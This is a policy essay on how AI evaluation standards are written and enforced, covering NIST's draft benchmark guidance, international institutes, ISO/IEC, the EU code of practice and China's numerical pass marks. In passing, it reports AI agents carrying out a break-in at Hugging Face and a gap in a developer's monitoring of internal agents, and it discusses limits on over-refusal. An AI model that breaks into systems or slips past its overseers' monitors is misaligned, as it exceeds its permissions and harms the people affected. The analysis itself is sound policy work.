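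Defenders of outside assessment can point to unwelcome findings that evaluators have published. METR described the hole in Anthropic's monitoring, and its November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. These cases show that dependence doesn't always stop evaluators from publishing such findings, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, because outsiders can't count the findings that were never published.

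Voluntary assessment makes evaluators more dependent on developers, because a developer that dislikes its evaluator can stop being evaluated. Under a legal duty it could only change evaluators, and a rule requiring it to explain the change publicly would discourage even that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that voluntary assessment also penalises openness, because a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity and lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids. A legal duty should also create steady demand that attracts more evaluators, though training them will take years.

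These replies support compulsory assessment that goes beyond auditing paperwork. Legislators could start with a few narrow claims that existing evaluators know how to test, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its internal agents, and add others as methods and staff improve. They could also bar companies from using a passed audit as a defence when harm comes from something the auditor never examined.

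## Who writes the standards and how they gain force

When a law calls for outside assessment of AI models, the assessor needs a testing method to follow. A method often starts as guidance from one agency. It spreads if other institutes agree to it, and becomes a consensus standard if a standards body adopts it. It binds people only when a contract, a code or a law refers to it.

A method can also skip stages. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through its own internal review, if the company otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST wrote that guidance to be voluntary, but a company operating in Texas now has a legal reason to follow it. The law refers to the most recent version, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the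 Texas legislature.

### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing the United States has to an official method for benchmarking language models. CAISI released it as a draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. The draft covers automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to reporting results, and sets no pass marks. It is written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines on other types of evaluation.

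NIST's draft guidance is voluntary, but California's SB 53 gives large developers some reason to consider it. They must explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and best practices that the industry agrees on. The law doesn't name a specific document, so a developer could cite NIST's guidance or choose something less demanding.

NIST has changed its vocabulary since January. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". So NIST describes its November draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, as guidance on "SI-driven" uplift, and CAISI has become CAISSI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common terminology for artificial intelligence in 2022, so a contract that cites both the new NIST documents and the ISO/IEC terminology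 may need a clause explaining that they concern the same technology.

Two of the public commenters on NIST AI 800-2 asked for a wider scope. One was the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, which had used the draft to test whether language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to buyers. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chose what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later step correctly and never check whether the recommendations changed with the buyer's race.

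In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups ask for two kinds of discrimination test in fields such as housing, lending and employment. The first is for disparate treatment, where a system gives different answers to identical requests from people of different races, sexes or other protected groups. The second is for disparate impact, where one group gets worse outcomes even when the system seems to treat everyone alike. An average score can hide both. For example, if a system gives good recommendations to 95 per cent of buyers in a group that makes up four-fifths of its customers, but to only 70 per cent of everyone else, its overall score is still 90 per cent.

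The groups also want stricter evaluation for high-stakes uses, monitoring after a system goes into service, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. In some of these requests, they ask NIST to "require" things, which it can't do through voluntary guidance. But a housing authority could make the same tests a condition of its contract with a supplier.

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate measure from accuracy. In more than 500 benchmark runs, they had found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Most agents also couldn't predict which tasks they would fail, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends running each task several times and reporting how serious the failures are. Deleting a customer database is a far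 more serious failure than returning an answer in the wrong format, but each counts as one failed task.

Running an evaluation several times would help almost anyone who relies on the result, so repeated runs belong in general guidance, although five runs cost about five times as much as one. Tests for housing discrimination need expertise that most evaluators lack and would fit better in a separate document for that field. The general guidance could still include a step for evaluators to check whether such a document exists.

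### Agreement among the institutes

Guidance carries more weight when several governments support it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It later dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

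CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agree, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of an evaluation beforehand, make their work repeatable in principle and check its quality even when money is short. They also agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one place may not work in another.

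Such general points are easy to accept but would rarely settle an argument about a particular score. The members had not decided whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, which is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. According to UK AISI, they agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing whole systems, which covers realistic test environments and ways to measure both a system's result and how the system reached it.

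The first full guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and gives much more practical detail than the February list. But it does not cover how to build a test, tests of safeguards, propensity tests, uplift studies or assessments that need subject-matter experts. The Network says that many of the practices also apply to agents, but refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems that agents raise.

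These exclusions cover much of what governments worried about in 2026. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a safeguard, and agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives officials no advice on what to do after they receive a properly conducted evaluation. The Network may cover some of these subjects later, and AISI reports that agents will get particular attention in its next work.

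Neither document commits the members to accept one another's results. The July guidance relies heavily on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for details. If NIST changes the draft substantially, the Network will have to revise its guidance or leave evaluators with references to an outdated text.

The members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement preliminary and lists the US aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". China is not a member. The Network can therefore help its members compare results, but a method it agrees on would still need acceptance elsewhere to become a world standard.

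### Formal international standards

ISO and IEC, which have members from most of the world, including China, write consensus standards for AI through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. National bodies comment and vote on drafts over multiple rounds, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years. The process is slow partly because opponents get a chance to object, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the result later.

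ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules give them some legal weight. Under these rules, governments should normally base technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that invented an unusual AI test might have to justify it to its trading partners.

So far SC 42 has produced more on vocabulary and management than on measurement. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report NIST commissioned, Lane (2026) quotes NIST's observation that relatively few of the subcommittee's projects had been about measurement, and that none dealt with measuring how AI systems in use affect society. One of the few measurement projects is ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, which describes ways to measure how well a machine-learning model sorts things into categories. A bank could use it to compare two programs that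 label payments as fraudulent or legitimate. It would be much less useful for testing an agent that spends a day writing software, because that work doesn't consist of sorting things into categories. SC 42 has since been working on a broader series about testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119.

### How EU law relies on standards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not contain those protocols, and when the EU passed it in 2024, few existing protocols could reasonably be called standardised.

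A code of practice fills the gap for now. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Meta's models are still subject to the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

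Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. These requirements are sensible, but they leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose a developer's model scores 60 per cent on a test, then 52 per cent when an outside evaluator repeats it. The reproducibility requirement alone does not settle whether those results are close enough. The Commission would have to decide, and the developer could argue that a different decision was just as reasonable.

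In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Patricia Paskov and colleagues proposed that the EU set up a permanent taskforce on evaluation standards within the bodies created by the AI Act. The taskforce could specify how closely two results must agree for each kind of test, and change the figure as methods improved. It could work faster than a formal standards committee, but it would need enough staff and enough independence from the developers whose models it studied.

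CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing standards for a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, and its request did not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models. The standards were due in 2025 but ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because of the delay.

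One of these standards becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. The standard is optional, but a company that uses its own method has to prove that the method is good enough, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

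### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in setting pass marks. GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services. It developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and keeps that document's numerical approach. Under TC260-003, a company had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000 and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those drawn. The service also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

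The pair of limits on refusals is well designed, because a service can't pass by refusing everything. The 90 per cent rule is less carefully designed, because a service below the threshold can pass by chance. A service that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time has about a 17 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions. If the company could repeat the test five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 60 per cent.

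The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so it is not compulsory in itself. But companies must register AI services that could influence public opinion with the authorities before offering them to the public. Officials have used TC260-003 in that process, so a company that ignored the recommended tests would risk being unable to launch.

The pass marks also depend on what the Chinese government means by security. Companies must test for content that conflicts with "core socialist values", as well as for risks such as discrimination and commercial violations. A foreign buyer would learn from a pass that the service met those requirements, but much less about whether it was safe by the buyer's own definition.

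| Document | Who wrote it | What it covers | Does it set a pass mark? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | CAISI | Automated benchmarks | No | No |
| International Network's points of agreement (February 2026) | Government bodies from ten members | General principles of evaluation | No | No |
| International Network's guidance (July 2026) | The same bodies | Existing automated tests, mostly of models | No | No |
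| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Independent experts, for the Commission | Evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No | Those who sign it can use it to show that they obey the Act |
| CEN-CENELEC standards for the AI Act | European standards organisations | High-risk AI systems | Depends on the standard | Optional, with a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them |
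| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | SC 42 | How well a model sorts things into categories | No | Only if a contract or law refers to it |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 | Generative AI services | Yes | Recommended, but it matters for registration |

China could set pass marks partly because one government decided what was acceptable. The International Network's ten members would have to agree on that, and each has its own laws on speech, privacy and discrimination.

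### Would a standard be out of date on arrival?

Evaluation methods can become obsolete within a year or two. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete is now doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued through three years of a standards committee's work, the length would double ten times, and models would be able to complete tasks about 1,000 times as long as when the committee started. A test that seemed impossibly hard at the committee's first meeting could be trivial by publication.

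The usual reply is to standardise procedures before pass marks. A rule that evaluators must state their purpose, record the model version and report uncertainty would have been good advice in 2020 and will probably still be good advice in 2030. But procedures can also go out of date. A standard from early 2025 that fixed a single token budget would have been obsolete by the end of that year, while one that required scores at several budgets would have lasted better.

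A procedure without a pass mark also gives officials no threshold for deciding when to act. In June 2026 the US government acted against Fable 5 even though no threshold had been published. For the most serious dangers, a provisional threshold with an expiry date seems better than waiting for a perfect one. The expiry date would have to be close, because at the rate METR reports, the length of tasks models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which is far too slow for a threshold but may be fine for a definition of "test item".

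Review dates only help if laws adopt the revisions. A law that cites the 2026 edition of a standard will still require that edition after experts have abandoned it. If the law instead cites the latest edition, as Texas's does, an unelected body can change what companies must do. Legislators could limit that power by deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

### Gaming a fixed test

When a test has consequences, some people try to pass it without having the quality it measures. NFHA and its allies warn NIST that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures. If the framework leaves out discrimination, developers have less reason to spend money on reducing it. The problem therefore starts when the framework's writers choose what to test, even before any questions leak.

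Hidden questions, like those in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, address part of the problem. A standard can call for hidden questions without naming a particular test. It could specify how to write them, who may see them, how often to replace them and how to check that the new ones are about as hard as the old.

Writing all those new questions costs money, and an agency with a small budget might keep a set for too long or hand the work to a company with interests of its own. The US government already uses private help to write tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. The benchmark may still be good, but the government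 should have somebody without a stake in a developer check it before any decision depends on it.

### Who has time to sit on the committee

Large companies have more influence over standards than most other participants because they have the staff to attend years of meetings and the models to test each proposal on. CAISI based its draft partly on its work with leading US AI organisations. That experience was probably the best available, but a method that suits those companies' tools and budgets may be expensive for a university or a new firm. For example, many small evaluators could not comply with a standard that required them to repeat each task 20 times at the largest token budget, though Google easily could.

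Outsiders cannot easily tell how much companies influenced NIST AI 800-2, because NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received. People could obtain some of them under public disclosure rules, and the civil rights groups and the Princeton researchers published their own. If NIST published every comment, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main requests, readers could see whether a change came from a developer, a customer or a tenant's advocate.

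Lane points out that governments can also use technical standards as trade barriers to protect a home market. For example, a country might require a test that only domestic laboratories may run, and then take a year to approve each foreign model.

But large companies also have an advantage when there is no standard. They can publish results from their own tests and rely on their reputation, while a new company has to persuade each customer that its method is sound. Lane notes that a widely adopted standard cuts costs, especially for small and medium-sized firms. The argument against letting incumbents write the rules is therefore mainly a reason to improve the committee that writes them. Governments could pay the expenses of small firms and public-interest groups, publish comments, and limit how many seats any one industry can hold.

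### One test for every language and use

A shared test may work badly for people it was not designed for. Suppose the International Network agreed on an English-language test of whether chatbots resist helping with fraud. A model that passed might still help a fraudster who wrote in Swahili, because its developer had trained the safeguards mostly on English. Kenya's institute would be right not to rely on the result alone. Translating the questions would help, but common frauds differ between countries, and a literal translation might describe a kind of bank transfer that hardly anyone in Kenya uses.

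Authorities could resolve most of the disagreement by combining a common core with local tests. The core could cover abilities that depend little on location, such as finding flaws in software, along with rules for keeping logs and calculating uncertainty. Kenya could then accept another institute's results for the core and spend its own money on fraud questions written and marked by Swahili speakers. The same arrangement would work for different uses within one country. A housing agency could accept the general results and add pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race.

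The arrangement has a political weakness because authorities have to agree on what goes into the core. Anything left out falls to the people who care about it, who may have the least money. For this reason, NFHA wants NIST to treat discrimination as part of the core for high-stakes uses. It also asks NIST to pay for public benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice, so that a small agency could run a local test without inventing one.

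### Finding out whether standards work

There is little evidence about whether standards have any effect, though most arguments for and against AI standards assume they do. Lane, an economist, found very little earlier work on whether standards in any field achieve their goals, and almost none on emerging technologies. People in standards bodies often treat publishing a standard as the goal, so nobody collects data on what happens afterwards.

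Lane suggests working out beforehand how a standard is supposed to lead to a benefit. The inputs include experts' time and earlier research, the activities are meetings and drafting, and the output is the document. The outcomes come when people use it, and the goals are broader benefits such as innovation and justified trust in AI. A standards body controls only the steps up to publication. Adoption is the most important outcome to measure, since a standard that nobody uses has no benefit. Lane proposes measuring it through downloads, citations and surveys, and by checking whether published work is consistent with the standard.

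Evaluators' own reports would be a better measure of NIST AI 800-2's influence than downloads. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of public results lacked a basic fact, and that figure could serve as the baseline. If somebody repeated their count a year after NIST finalised its guidance and the figure had fallen to 70 per cent, reporting would clearly have improved. It still wouldn't be clear that the guidance was the cause, because customers might have started demanding better reports anyway.

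Lane therefore wants an estimate of what would have happened without the standard, known as a counterfactual. Organisations that adopt a voluntary standard may have been more careful to begin with, so comparing them with the rest is misleading. Suppose that before the guidance came out, 30 per cent of future adopters' reports gave uncertainty estimates, compared with 15 per cent of other organisations' reports. A year later the figures are 60 and 35 per cent. Adopters improved by 30 points, but the others improved by 20 without adopting the guidance. The best estimate of its effect is therefore 30 − 20 = 10 points, rather than the full 30 points or the adopters' 25-point lead. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the guidance.

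An experiment could also test whether an evaluation standard works. NIST could give 40 teams the same model and the same question about it, and ask 20 of them, chosen at random, to follow the guidance. If the guidance works, those teams' scores should be closer together than the others'. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points among the teams with the guidance and 8 among those without it. With 20 teams in each group, that difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With ten in each, it could easily be due to chance. Finding 40 competent teams would be hard, though students or company staff might be able to do the simpler steps. NIST would also need to check that the teams had not all made the same mistake. One way would be to use a model whose abilities it had already measured thoroughly.

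Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, and that a full evaluation may be impossible where there are too few cases or too many other influences. The report is a starting point for discussion and does not represent NIST's views. It also claims that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation", which ought to be tested using the report's own method. Such standards may well increase innovation, but a committee can consult everyone and still produce a standard that slows testing without improving it.

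Final results could take a long time. Lane cites agricultural research, where returns most often took 11 to 20 years. An AI testing method will probably be obsolete by then, so NIST would need to rely on earlier signs, such as whether evaluators follow the guidance and whether their results agree more closely. Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, and NIST can still do that for its benchmark guidance if it is still a draft. If results differ as much among teams that follow the draft as among teams that don't, NIST could rewrite it before a legislature makes it compulsory.
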